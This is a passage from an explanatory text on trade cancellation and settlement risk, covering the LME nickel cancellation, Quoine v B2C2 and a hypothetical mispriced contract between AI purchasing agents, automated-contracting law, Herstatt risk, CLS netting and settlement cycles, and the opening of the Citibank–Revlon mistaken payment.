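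The position reports probably matter most, because they could show the exchange a position like Tsingshan's before a squeeze begins. A daily price limit gives short sellers more time to find cash, but it can also keep them from closing their positions, because nobody will sell to them if everyone thinks nickel is worth more than the limit allows. The clearing house then has to collect margin based on a price it knows is too low.

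### Does a rescue make clearing houses careless?

Heilbron worries most that cancelling trades could leave clearing houses less prepared for the next crisis. A clearing house that will lose its own money when members default has a reason to check their finances and demand enough collateral. If a sister exchange can cancel the trades that would have caused the defaults, the clearing house keeps its money however badly it prepared. LME Clear kept its $22.75 million when the LME cancelled the nickel trades.

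That sum was less than 1% of the loss the exchange predicted, so it seems too small to have motivated anyone much. Before 2022, hardly anyone expected an exchange to cancel a whole morning's trades, yet the LME group still had poor controls, so the threat of losing the money had not worked very well.

Losing customers is probably a greater threat to a clearing house, and Heilbron reports that nickel trading on the LME fell after the cancellation. In the following quarter, large US banks' credit ratings of LME Clear fell by 2.5 to 3 notches relative to their ratings of other clearing houses. The banks may have been reacting to how close LME Clear came to disaster rather than to the cancellation, so this is only weak evidence that a clearing house suffers for cancelling trades.

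The incentive problem looks more serious for members and their clients. Members who might lose their share of a $1.1 billion fund have good reason to demand strict limits on each other's risks. Cancellation protected that fund at the expense of firms like Elliott, which was not a member. It also helped large short sellers because their positions were dangerous to everyone else. A small company that bought back its nickel at the top of an ordinary price spike would have had to bear the loss. Tokyo's rule for impossible deliveries has the same flaw, since it offers a rescue when the problem is big enough. The Office of Financial Research's *Lessons from Trade Cancellation at the LME in March 2022* also warns that poorly managed trading by clients can threaten financial stability.

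Traders could be less willing to sell in the next squeeze if they fear their trades will be cancelled, a fear that may also have kept buyers away in May 2010. Elliott and Jane Street were selling on Tuesday morning, and the price had already fallen by a fifth from its peak before the exchange stopped trading. Nobody seems to have measured whether such firms now sell less.

Cancelling the trades still looks better than making the $19.75 billion margin call. LME members also traded copper, aluminium and other metals for clients who had nothing to do with nickel, and those markets stayed open. If seven members had failed at once, many of those clients would have suffered. Cancellation did less harm because it took a morning's profits from funds that could afford to lose them. The exchange's case against Elliott's alternative is weaker, because members had just paid about $7 billion and might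 well have found another $570 million. The exchange had to choose between bad options on Tuesday partly because it had refused to set a price limit on Monday.

Heilbron suggests allowing mass cancellation only after a clearing house has lost its own capital or part of its default fund. But the clearing house would first have to declare a member in default, which could start the spiral that cancellation is meant to prevent. Exchanges could instead be required to compensate traders for cancelled profits, up to a fixed amount. That would make cancellation expensive without delaying it, but the amount would have to be much larger than LME Clear's $22.75 million, which would have covered less than 2% of the profits cancelled that morning.

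## Quoine v B2C2: reversing contracts made by trading programs

The London Metal Exchange won in court because its users had accepted a rule that let it cancel trades. Quoine, which ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, had told its users that filled orders were irreversible. But in April 2017 it reversed some trades that computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The trading firm B2C2 sued after losing its windfall from those trades.

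Nobody was watching when the trades took place, so the courts had to decide who can make a mistake, and who can notice one, when both sides leave the trading to programs.

### How ether came to cost ten bitcoins

Quoine ran a platform where users traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine also did about 98% of the market-making on the platform. Its Quoter Program read prices on other exchanges and placed orders based on them.

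On 13 April Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the Quoter Program, which then stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No alert went out because such alerts were turned off. Over the next six days, traders filled most of the remaining orders.

Two users, the trading firm Pulsar and a trader, Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform monitored these loans by calculating what it would cost to buy the ether back from the current sell orders. Suppose a trader owes 100 ether and has 6 bitcoins as collateral. At the usual price of 0.04 bitcoin, buying the ether back costs 4 bitcoins and the loan is safe. If only 60 ether are on offer at that price and the next 40 cost 0.10 each, the total is 6.4 bitcoins, which is more than the collateral. The platform then immediately buys the ether at the best price available, however high.

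On the night of 19 April, forced purchases like this filled the remaining sell orders in order of price, lowest first, until they reached B2C2's, at 10 bitcoins per ether or just under. In 13 trades, B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for 309 ether that were worth about 12 bitcoins. The platform didn't check whether the buyers could pay, and it spent 3,000 bitcoins on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

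B2C2's program based its prices on the 20 best orders already on the platform and could not run without orders. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed the program, had therefore given it a "deep price" of 10 bitcoins to use when there were too few. He also meant this price to protect B2C2 if something very unusual happened in the market. Like the one-cent stub quotes of May 2010, the deep price was a placeholder at which hardly anyone expected to trade.

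At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine, under pressure from Pulsar, cancelled the trades that day and moved the coins back.

### Why the reversal was a breach

Quoine told users in its terms that once the platform had filled an order, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only the users. The judges held that it bound Quoine too, because the wording made no exception for the platform's owner. They also refused to read an unwritten power to cancel into the contract, because such a power would contradict the written terms.

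Quoine had posted a risk statement on its website in March 2017, warning that it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The court held that this never became part of the contract, because Quoine had not told users that it was changing the terms. The majority added that the warning would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered system failures that produced a price the user had not intended, and B2C2's program had quoted the price Boonen gave it. On Quoine's reading, the platform could have cancelled any trade it considered unreasonable.

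Some exchanges have a power that broad, as CME does over futures trades, but their users agree to it before they trade. In September 2017, Quoine added a clause allowing it to reverse abnormal trades, but this was too late to cover B2C2's trades five months earlier.

### Whose knowledge counts

Quoine's main remaining argument was that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. Singapore law offers two ways out when only one party is mistaken:

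- **Common law.** The contract is void, as if it had never existed, if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew it. Deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing.
- **Equity**, a more flexible set of rules that judges developed to soften the common law. The contract is voidable, which means that a court can set it aside, if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably.

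At common law, a mistake about the background to a deal isn't enough to undo it. In an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats, thinking they were old. The judges held that he was bound even if the farmer who sold them knew of his mistake, unless the farmer also knew that the trainer believed old oats were part of the bargain.

The majority held that Pulsar's and Tomita's mistake did not justify reversing their contracts with B2C2. Their orders were to buy at the best available price, and the platform did so. They had wrongly assumed that the platform would work properly, but the contracts contained no term to that effect.

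The judges still considered what B2C2 knew, in case the mistake did count. The programs on both sides were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at the programmer's state of mind from the time of programming until the contract was made. They asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept 10 bitcoins, and whether he chose the price to exploit that.

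The trial judge had found that Boonen did not, and the majority agreed. Boonen had thought a trade at the deep price unlikely and had not considered forced purchases. The email about a breakdown did not change this finding, because it showed only what B2C2 knew after the contracts were made.

Because the court considers what the programmer knew up to the time of the contract, a programmer who learns that another firm's system has broken, and leaves his own program running to profit from it, cannot rely on his ignorance when he wrote the code. But a programmer who never asks why anyone would accept an absurd price is fairly safe, so the rule gives programmers some reason not to ask.

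### Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, the only judge to dissent, agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no power to cancel and that the common law of mistake did not help it. But he would have set the trades aside in equity. He asked whether any reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen at once that the trades resulted from a fundamental error. B2C2's email showed that it had recognised such an error.

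Mance thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown, or believe that a trade at 10 bitcoins could only ever be a mistake. When people make contracts themselves, judges compare the price with the market that day. For example, if a seller quotes a price per pound for something that everyone sells by the piece, a buyer who knows the market will realise it is a slip. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and saw no reason to ignore the market just because the parties had left the work to machines.

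Mance also answered the main objections. He thought that certainty is important in business but that justice sometimes outweighs it. Quoine had been careless, but so are most people who make mistakes, and a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades. Quoine could have protected itself with better terms, but the law helps many victims of misrepresentation who could have done the same. If B2C2's program had already sold the bitcoins to an innocent buyer, a court could refuse to undo the trade. Mance preferred equity to the common law because it allows for that.

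The majority's best reply is that both sides chose to let programs bind them and kept no right to review the results. A court that checks afterwards whether a price was reasonable gives them a right they did not bargain for.

On these facts, the dissent is more persuasive. B2C2 recognised the error within hours and had done little in reliance on the trades. Its program had sold almost a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges, so the reversal could have left it with only one side of a trade, like the hedged buyers of May 2010. But it could presumably have bought those bitcoins back the next day for about what it had sold them for. If Quoine had waited a month in a rising market, B2C2 could have lost a lot. Mance's test is also harder to apply to smaller errors, because a price 30% from the market price might be a mistake or just a bad deal.

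### Money instead of bitcoins

B2C2 won its case, but Quoine's reversal of the trades stood. The trial judge refused to make Quoine return the roughly 3,085 bitcoins it had taken from B2C2's account, because their price had risen a lot since the trades and Quoine would have had to buy them at the new price. In May 2019, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) confirmed that B2C2 was entitled only to money, and left the amount for later assessment.

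B2C2 had also argued that Quoine held the bitcoins on trust, which would have made Quoine a caretaker of its customers' property. The trial judge agreed, but the Singapore Court of Appeal did not. The coins in Quoine's wallet did not have to match the balances in its database, so the judges compared the arrangement to a bank deposit. If an exchange fails, its creditors generally cannot claim assets that it holds on trust.

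The appeal ruling came in February 2020, almost three years after the trades. An exchange whose rules allow it can cancel a trade the same day, but a party to an ordinary contract usually needs either the other side's consent or a court order.

### Two purchasing agents and a $4 million order

Suppose two manufacturers let AI agents buy parts and resell surplus ones. One needs 10,000 bearings, which usually cost $4 each, and the other has 10,000 to spare. The agents negotiate overnight. The buyer's agent has been told that delivery is urgent, and it keeps raising its offer. By morning the firms have a signed contract at $400 a bearing, or $4 million for goods worth $40,000. Nobody who built or set up either agent foresaw this. Managers at both firms see immediately that something has gone wrong, but the seller insists on the contract.

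The seller has not delivered the bearings and the buyer has not paid, but the contract still binds the buyer. If the buyer refuses delivery, the seller can sell the bearings elsewhere for $40,000 and sue for the remaining $3.96 million.

Under the majority's test, the seller would probably win, because nobody on its side knew about the error before the contract existed. Under Mance's test, the buyer would win, because any reasonable trader would see that the price was a mistake. Changing the facts shows where the two tests part:

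| What happened | Majority's test | Mance's test |
|---|---|---|
| $400 a bearing, and nobody notices until morning | Contract probably stands | Buyer can escape |
| $5 a bearing, and nobody notices until morning | Contract stands | Contract stands, since a buyer in a hurry might pay that |
| $400, and the seller's manager notices at midnight but lets the agent sign | Buyer may escape | Buyer can escape |
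| $400, and the seller had told its agent to look for malfunctioning buyers | Buyer may escape | Buyer can escape |
| $400, and an innocent lender has already bought the seller's right to the money | Contract probably stands | Court may refuse to undo it |

The majority's column has "may" because the buyer would still have to show that it made the right kind of mistake. The seller could argue that the buyer's agent did not misstate the price when it offered $400, and that the buyer was mistaken only about how the agent would behave.

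A court might not apply the majority's test to these agents, since the judges designed it for deterministic programs. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on mistake in Singapore law, discusses non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement. It is also unclear who counts as an AI agent's programmer. The company that trained the underlying model knows nothing about bearings, so the employee who wrote the agent's instructions seems a better candidate.

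The majority's approach works even less well here than it did with B2C2, because the less predictable an agent is, the less its owner can know in advance about the contracts it will make, and the harder it is to reverse the owner's windfalls. The approach does give buyers a strong reason to limit what their agents can spend. The buyer could have set a maximum of $10 a bearing, much as Knight Capital could have installed an automatic stop. But $3.96 million is a very large penalty for forgetting to set a limit, and the seller has done nothing to earn it.

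### Laws for automated errors

US law has a rule for errors made when dealing with a program, but it mostly protects people who press the wrong key. The rule comes from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

A shopper might type 100 instead of 10 on a website that takes the order without asking her to confirm it. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, an individual can avoid the effect of an error she made when dealing with another person's "electronic agent", such as the shop's ordering program. The main condition, included in the New Jersey Statutes, is that the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. A confirmation page would therefore usually defeat her claim, so shops have a reason to add one.

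Under the Maine Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, she must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and she must not have used or benefited from them. The shop's terms cannot remove this right.

None of this helps the manufacturer with the $4 million order, because no individual dealt with the seller's agent. A shopper whose AI agent orders 100 of an item by mistake probably has the same difficulty, because the agent made the mistake, not her. She may have to rely on the shop's refund policy.

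Another rule covers transmission errors between parties that have agreed on a procedure for detecting them. A party that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of an error if the other party would have caught it by following the procedure too. This rule would not cover the $400 offer, which arrived exactly as the buyer's agent sent it. When neither rule applies, the ordinary law of mistake does, and a US court would have to decide for itself whose knowledge matters.

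The Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses the problem more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in 2024 as a text that countries can enact. According to the UN Information Service (2024), it covers contracts that use AI and transactions between machines. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the person using it for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The offer of $400 is therefore the buyer's.

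An optional provision, Article 8, would let the buyer out of the contract if the buyer could not reasonably have expected what its agent did, and the seller knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the buyer did not expect it. A price 100 times too high probably meets the first condition, unless the buyer had seen its agent do something similar before.

The second condition depends on when the seller has to know, which Article 8 does not specify. If what the seller's manager realised in the morning counts, the result is the same as Mance's. If only knowledge before signing counts, the seller has a better chance, though the buyer would not have to prove unconscionable conduct, which it would have to prove in Singapore. According to its guide to the law, UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to judge a party's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances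 in which someone put it into operation, but left the question to judges.

Unlike the American shopper's right, Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. A platform could therefore try to exclude it with a term like Quoine's.

### Terms that firms can write themselves

The European Law Institute, which drafts proposals for European law, adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms for contracts between businesses. The institute has not yet approved the draft, which is dated 28 May 2026. Standard terms could be useful sooner than a model law because two firms can adopt them without waiting for a legislature.

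The two manufacturers, for example, could agree that either may cancel a contract until noon the next day if the price is more than double, or less than half, a published market price. That would undo the $4 million order without a lawsuit and would not affect an order at $5 a bearing. But a seller who gets an unusually good price could not safely count on the money until noon. Most firms trading bearings could probably accept that, but a bitcoin trader would find it harder because the market price may have changed a lot by then.

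## Herstatt Bank and the linking of two payments

If a firm has already paid and the other side goes bankrupt before delivering, a right to cancel the contract does little to help. Several banks were in this position on 26 June 1974, when German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily in currency trading. The banks had paid Herstatt in Deutsche Marks earlier that day but never received the dollars they expected in New York a few hours later.

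The trades failed because a currency trade consists of two payments, often in different time zones, and one had become final before the other took place. Nobody had typed a wrong number or agreed to an absurd price. Banks and central banks eventually linked the two payments so that neither goes through without the other.

### Half past three in Frankfurt

Herstatt was only the 35th-largest bank in Germany, according to Norman's *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt* (2015). The authorities closed it at 3:30 p.m. in Frankfurt, or 10:30 a.m. in New York. The New York bank that held Herstatt's dollar account then stopped all payments from the account, according to *Uncovering FX settlement risk* (Conway, Drehmann and colleagues, 2026). That bank was Chase Manhattan, according to American Banker's *Bankhaus Herstatt, Icon of Systemic Risk*.

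Suppose that two days earlier a US bank had agreed to sell Herstatt 25 million marks for $10 million:

| Frankfurt time, 26 June | New York time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | 5:00 a.m. | The US bank pays Herstatt 25 million marks |
| 3:30 p.m. | 10:30 a.m. | The authorities close Herstatt, and Chase stops its dollar payments |
| 8:00 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. | The US bank is still waiting for its $10 million |

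The US bank has lost $10 million, apart from whatever it can recover as one of many creditors in the liquidation. It might have expected to earn a few thousand dollars on the trade.

If the authorities had closed Herstatt a day earlier, the US bank would still have had its marks, but it would have had to sell them to somebody else, possibly at a worse price. If the mark had fallen by 2% in the meantime, the bank would have received $9.8 million and lost $200,000. By paying first, it risked losing the full $10 million.

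Bankers still call this Herstatt risk. It is easy to underestimate because it lasts only a few hours and almost never causes a loss. But a large bank may have hundreds of trades with the same counterparty settling on the same day, and if the counterparty fails after receiving the bank's payments but before making its own, the bank can lose the full value of every trade.

### New York makes payments reversible

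Banks in New York reacted by holding back their own payments until they had received enough from others. If every bank does that, nobody gets paid. For two or three days in a row, the city's clearing system ran until 1 a.m.

On 1 July the New York Clearing House, the association of banks that ran the system, tried to get money moving by letting banks recall a payment until the morning of the next business day. A bank that is unsure about a counterparty has less reason to delay a payment if it can take the money back.

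The rule moved the uncertainty to the banks that received the money. Suppose a London bank receives $10 million on Monday and passes it on to a customer that evening. If the sender recalls the payment on Tuesday morning, the London bank has to find another $10 million or get the money back from its customer. To be safe, it should not use Monday's money until Tuesday.

The London banks complained by telex on 16 July that the rule was having severe financial and commercial repercussions, and asked New York to drop it. The Dutch bankers' association sent a similar message a week later. Two Swiss banks had begun sending sterling on condition that they could recall it if the matching dollars did not arrive, and the London banks refused these payments.

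Norman found accounts of the effects in the Bank of England's archive. The bank Schroders could still borrow as much as it wanted for six months, but arranging this took half a day instead of five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet, a smaller bank, could not get currency quotes in Switzerland, and some London banks had removed it from their lists of acceptable counterparties.

According to a New York Fed official, banks had at first recalled only two or three payments a day, all involving small banks. Most of the harm therefore seems to have come from the possibility of a recall, much as the fear of cancellation may have kept buyers away in May 2010. But the recall rule was introduced when people were wondering which bank would fail next, and Schroders blamed Herstatt for its troubles. The archive doesn't show how much of the harm came from the rule and how much from the fear of more bank failures.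 Conway and colleagues write that the turmoil subsided only after the major central banks signalled they were ready to lend.

### How CLS links two payments

Banks took almost thirty years to build an institution that dealt with the problem, as Schenk (2024) notes in *Moving Money*. CLS Bank, owned by large financial institutions, opened in 2002 with seven currencies and now handles eighteen. It uses payment versus payment, which means the payment in one currency becomes final only if the payment in the other does too.

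Suppose that on Monday Bank A sells Bank B €100 million for $110 million, with settlement on Wednesday. The times below are in Central European Time and come from CLS (2022) and CLS's *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures Disclosure* (2017).

1. **Matching.** Each bank sends CLS an instruction describing the trade. CLS checks that the two agree and stores them until Wednesday.
2. **Withdrawal.** Until midnight on Tuesday night, either bank can withdraw its instruction alone. From then until 6:30 a.m., they can only do so together.
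3. **Netting.** At midnight CLS adds up everything each member is due to pay and receive in each currency, and tells it the net amounts. It sends a revised version at 6:30.
4. **Settlement.** From 7:00, CLS takes the stored pairs one at a time. It moves €100 million from A's account to B's and $110 million from B's account to A's, simultaneously. Both transfers are then final.
5. **Funding.** The members pay what they owe into CLS's accounts at the central banks, by 10:00 for some currencies and by noon for the rest. CLS pays out what it owes, and every account normally ends the day at zero.

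CLS starts settling payments before all the money has arrived, so Bank A may owe it euros for a few hours. To limit the risk, CLS settles a pair of payments only if both banks would still pass three tests. Each bank's account must have a total value above zero across all currencies, even after a deduction in case exchange rates move. The amount the bank owes in each currency must stay below a limit for that currency, and the total it owes across all currencies must stay below another limit. If Bank A never pays its euros, CLS should therefore hold enough of A's other currencies to cover them.

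Suppose Bank A fails on Tuesday evening and the trade does not settle. Bank B keeps its $110 million, but it still needs euros. If the euro has risen by 1%, B pays $111.1 million for them elsewhere and loses $1.1 million. It may also struggle to find the euros in time. CLS does not cover either problem because, unlike LME Clear, it is not a central counterparty and does not guarantee that any trade will settle.

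The failure can affect other members too. According to CLS's *Best Practices for Nostro Agents and Nostro Clients* (2026), CLS may ask them for extra money at short notice. They can refuse if the money would only help more trades settle, though some of their own trades may then stay unsettled. They have to pay if the money covers what they already owe on settled trades.

This is still a big improvement on 1974. A bank has no reason to hold back its dollars when it knows they will leave only if the euros arrive, so linking also makes a general freeze less likely. But linking protects only the payments that are linked. In the days before the UK government rescued Royal Bank of Scotland in October 2008, six years after CLS opened, banks delayed payments in CHAPS, the UK's main system for large sterling payments.

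### What netting saves

Linking two payments would be very expensive if every bank had to bring the full amount for every trade. Suppose three banks have traded currencies with each other and these dollar payments are due on the same morning:

| Bank | Has to pay | Is due to receive | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | $100 million to B | $95 million from C | Pays $5 million |
| B | $90 million to C | $100 million from A | Receives $10 million |
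| C | $95 million to A | $90 million from B | Pays $5 million |

The payments total $285 million, but $10 million is enough to settle them all, a saving of about 96%. The banks need a central system to do this. Offsetting debts only within each pair of banks would save nothing here, because each pair has just one dollar payment between them.

The actual savings are about as large. According to CLS's *Reimagining same-day FX* (2025), CLS was settling over $7 trillion of payment instructions a day, and netting reduced the money needed by 96%. A further step reduced it to around 1% of the total, or $70 billion. CLS's *Annual Report & Consolidated Accounts 31 December 2025* gives a higher daily average of $8.11 trillion for the year and a record of $22.9 trillion on 17 December. These totals count both sides of each trade.

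The further step, the in/out swap, brings back some Herstatt risk. Suppose one bank is due to pay a lot of dollars into CLS and receive a lot of euros, while another is in the opposite position. They add a trade with each other inside CLS, which shrinks both positions. Later that day they reverse it, generally outside CLS, so one bank may again pay before the other. In September and October 2024, these reversals averaged $163 billion a day. Banks evidently find cash expensive enough to accept this risk for a few hours.

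### Delivery versus payment

Delivery versus payment deals with the same problem for shares and bonds by transferring the securities only if the payment is also transferred. Central banks distinguish three models, depending on whether the system settles trades one by one (gross) or combines them (net).

Suppose a firm buys 1,000 shares for $50,000 and sells 900 of them to someone else for $45,000, with both trades settling on the same day:

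| Model | Shares | Money | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gross | Gross | Receives 1,000 shares and pays $50,000; delivers 900 and receives $45,000 |
| 2 | Gross | Net | Receives 1,000 shares and delivers 900; pays $5,000 at the end of the day |
| 3 | Net | Net | Receives 100 shares and pays $5,000 |

Model 1 is the simplest and safest, because each trade is complete as soon as it settles. The Federal Reserve's system for US government bonds works this way. But if the purchase settles first, the firm needs $50,000 for a while, even though it will spend only $5,000 overall.

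Under Model 2, the shares move during the day and the money moves at the end of the day. The Depository Trust Company uses this model for US shares. Sellers deliver before they are paid, so the system needs other safeguards, such as limiting how much each firm can owe and holding collateral against that debt.

Model 3 needs the fewest transfers but can cause the most disruption when a firm fails to pay. If a firm cannot pay its net amount, the operator may have to remove all of that firm's trades and recalculate what every other firm owes. A firm that expected to receive 100 shares may then have to deliver 200. This is a form of mass cancellation, and a central counterparty avoids it by guaranteeing the failed firm's trades.

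### A wrong price settles perfectly

Linked settlement ensures that neither side of a trade meets its obligation unless the other does too, but it does not prevent or undo a trade that should never have been made.

Suppose a dealer means to sell €10 million at $1.10 but types $1.01, and a buyer accepts. Both banks instruct CLS to exchange €10 million for $10.1 million. The instructions match and both banks have enough money, so on the settlement date each receives the amount due under the trade, and the dealer's bank has lost $900,000.

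Matching catches a mistake only when the two banks' records of a trade differ. If the buyer's bank had recorded the correct price of $1.10 and only the seller's bank had entered $1.01, the two instructions would not have matched and CLS would not have settled them.

Most of the disasters in earlier sections were of the second kind. A company that sold pounds at $1.15 during the 2016 crash could have settled through CLS without trouble. B2C2 and its counterparties received exactly the amounts of bitcoin and ether specified in their programs' trades. Mizuho's sale of shares that did not exist is a partial exception, because delivery versus payment lets a buyer keep its money until the shares arrive. But delivery versus payment could not have supplied the missing shares or determined what the buyers should get instead.

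Settlement also makes a trade harder to reverse. Before settlement, the parties can agree to cancel and no money has to move. After it, the dealer's bank has to return $10.1 million and the buyer €10 million. Whichever pays first takes the same risk that the banks took with Herstatt, so the reversal needs linked settlement too. The buyer must also agree to the reversal, and may not want to give up a $900,000 gain.

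### The trades outside the system

The latest official figures come from a BIS survey of dealers in 49 jurisdictions. Conway and colleagues report how currency trades settled on an average day in April 2025:

| Method | Amount per day | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Payment versus payment | $5.2 trillion | 36% |
| Within one banking group | $5.0 trillion | 35% |
| Netting between two parties before payment | $2.2 trillion | 15% |
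| Accounts where the dealer controls the timing | $0.5 trillion | 3% |
| Full amounts, with no protection | $1.4 trillion | 10% |

The methods in the middle rows reduce the danger without removing it. Two parts of the same bank are unlikely to cheat each other, but if the bank gets into trouble, the authorities in one country may freeze the money there. Netting reduced $2.2 trillion of obligations to $337 billion, which the parties still had to pay by other means. A dealer that controls the timing can wait until the customer has paid, which protects the dealer but may leave the customer exposed.

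Payment versus payment could have been used for $347 billion of the unprotected $1.4 trillion, about a quarter. Some of these trades may have missed the deadline. Some banks may have found the payment schedules too tight, or may not have wanted to rely on the banks that make payments to the system for them.

The rest could not have used it, for reasons that sometimes overlap. In 57% of these trades by value, the counterparty had no access to a suitable system, even through another bank. In 37%, the type of trade was ineligible, often because it had to settle the same day, and in 36% the currency pair was ineligible. Trades in currency pairs that CLS does not handle were about three times as likely to settle without protection.

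Whether things have improved since 2006 depends on the measure. Leaving out trades within banking groups, the unprotected share fell from 32% to 15%. But the market more than doubled, so the unprotected amount grew from about $1.3 trillion a day to $1.4 trillion. Most of the fall in the share came from netting. The share settling by payment versus payment barely changed, rising from 54% to 56%. (The BIS also ran surveys in 2019 and 2022, but it used different methods, so those results are not comparable.)

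Lambert (2026) argued in *The Last Look…* that the industry is already close to doing all it can and that central banks should move faster. The survey partly supports this. Private firms cannot add a currency to CLS if its country restricts foreign exchange or has no law making payments final, and they do not set the opening hours of central banks' payment systems. But banks could have protected another $347 billion a day without official help, and they can offer more of their customers indirect access. CLS's *Statement on the BIS 2025 Triennial Survey's assessment of FX settlement risk* (2026) recommends netting where payment versus payment is unavailable, which is sensible as long as the courts would uphold the netting agreement in a bankruptcy.

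Trades rarely fail to settle at all. Trades due in April 2025 that were still unsettled at the end of the month made up only 0.01% of the total. This suggests that routine errors seldom prevent settlement, but it is very little evidence about Herstatt risk, since no large bank collapsed that month.

### Shorter settlement and less time to catch mistakes

Settling sooner is the obvious way to reduce the time at risk. US shares moved from two-day to one-day settlement in May 2024, and the EU, the UK, Switzerland and Liechtenstein plan to follow on 11 October 2027. Most currency trades still take two days, which creates a problem for foreign investors.

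Suppose a fund in Paris buys US shares on Monday just before the New York market closes, normally 10 p.m. in Paris. It needs dollars on Tuesday to pay for them. To get the dollars through CLS, it has to confirm the share purchase, buy the dollars and submit its instruction by midnight. If it misses that deadline, it may have to buy the dollars on Tuesday for payment the same day, probably without protection.

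Before the US change, CLS estimated that this might affect about 1% of the value it settled, or $70 billion a day. The change had little effect on the amount settled outside protected systems, according to the Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *FX Market Preparedness for the UK, EU, Switzerland & Liechtenstein Move* (2025). Some firms moved dealing desks to other time zones, and others bought their dollars in advance. Danino-Lewis and Bullmann (2025), in *Future trends in FX settlement and back-office operations*, also noticed more funds trading currency before confirming the share purchase. This keeps the currency trade inside CLS, but if the purchase turns out to be a mistake, the fund has dollars it doesn't need.

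The European change should affect fewer currency trades, because CLS's timetable suits European hours. The committee cites estimates of $7 billion a day for the UK and $28 billion for the rest of Europe. It worries more about firms that the US change did not affect and that may not have prepared.

Faster settlement also leaves less time to find errors. If two banks agree a currency trade at 10 a.m. Central European Time on Monday and it settles on Wednesday, either can withdraw its instruction from CLS for the next 38 hours. If it settles on Tuesday, they have only 14 hours, and the staff who could spot a mistake will probably go home several hours before the deadline. Withdrawing the instruction keeps the money in place while the banks argue, but it does not cancel the trade.

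### What instant settlement costs

Settling more often also takes more cash, because fewer payments are available to offset each other at any one time. CLS and FNA, a company that simulates payment systems, measured this using 22 days of real CLS trades from November 2023. The trades covered seven major currencies and averaged $5.14 trillion a day. These are the amounts members would have had to pay in, before in/out swaps:

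| Settlement rounds per day | Reduction from netting | Cash needed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 95.8% | $178.9 billion |
| 2 | 95.2% | $205.7 billion |
| 3 | 94.8% | $227.2 billion |

A drop of one percentage point in netting increases the cash needed by 27%. In/out swaps would reduce the extra $48 billion to about $17 billion.

This test added rounds before the existing one at 7 a.m., but CLS found no demand for them. Rounds later in the day would be more useful because they could protect trades that must settle the day they are made. CLS estimates that market at about $500 billion a day or more and thinks later rounds could save it up to $240 billion in cash. The estimated saving looks optimistic because it assumes same-day trades would net almost as well as those in the main round. In CLS's earlier same-day service for US and Canadian dollars, netting saved only about half, and at that rate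 the savings would be below $100 billion. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee notes that earlier attempts at same-day settlement ended because of high costs and low volumes.

Some designers want to go further and settle each trade immediately on a shared ledger, a record that many institutions keep jointly. If the ledger holds both dollars and euros as digital tokens, a program can swap them in a single step, or move neither if one is missing. Neither party has to pay first, so there is no Herstatt risk. The BIS has been exploring longer-term options in projects such as Mariana and Agorá.

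The drawback is that both sides need the full amount before they can trade. In the example with three banks, netting settled $285 million of payments with $10 million. If all three have to pay at the same instant without netting, they need $285 million. They can manage with less by paying in turn. A pays B $100 million, B uses that to pay C $90 million, and C adds $5 million of its own to pay A $95 million. That takes $105 million, more than ten times as much as netting. It also works only if A is willing to pay first, and the New York banks were unwilling to do that in 1974.

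Danino-Lewis and Bullmann make a similar argument about stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value against an ordinary currency. All stablecoins together were worth around $300 billion, while $9.6 trillion of currency changed hands every day. About 99% of them were tied to the dollar, so they were of little use for swapping one currency for another, and nothing comparable to CLS's netting existed for them. Both authors work for CLS, which would lose business to a successful rival, but settling without netting would still require more cash. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee, which includes central banks, also thinks shorter settlement is unlikely to become standard for currencies soon, citing legal and technical obstacles and a lack of demand.

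Instant settlement would also leave no time to catch mistakes. When the dealer typed $1.01 instead of $1.10, the trade would have settled before he or she noticed, costing the bank $900,000. A shared ledger could instead collect trades for an hour and net them before settling. The banks would need less cash and would have up to an hour to notice the error, but settlement would no longer be instant.

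## Bank transfers and card payments

Rent, gifts and loan repayments go in only one direction, so banks have no second payment to link them to. A sender who makes a mistake has no matching payment to hold back, and needs the help of the recipient, a court or the payment system to get the money back.

### Citibank repays Revlon's loan by mistake

In 2020 Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to Revlon, a cosmetics company, and passed Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August it meant to send them $7.8 million in interest but instead sent about $900 million of its own money, enough to repay the entire outstanding loan (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2022).

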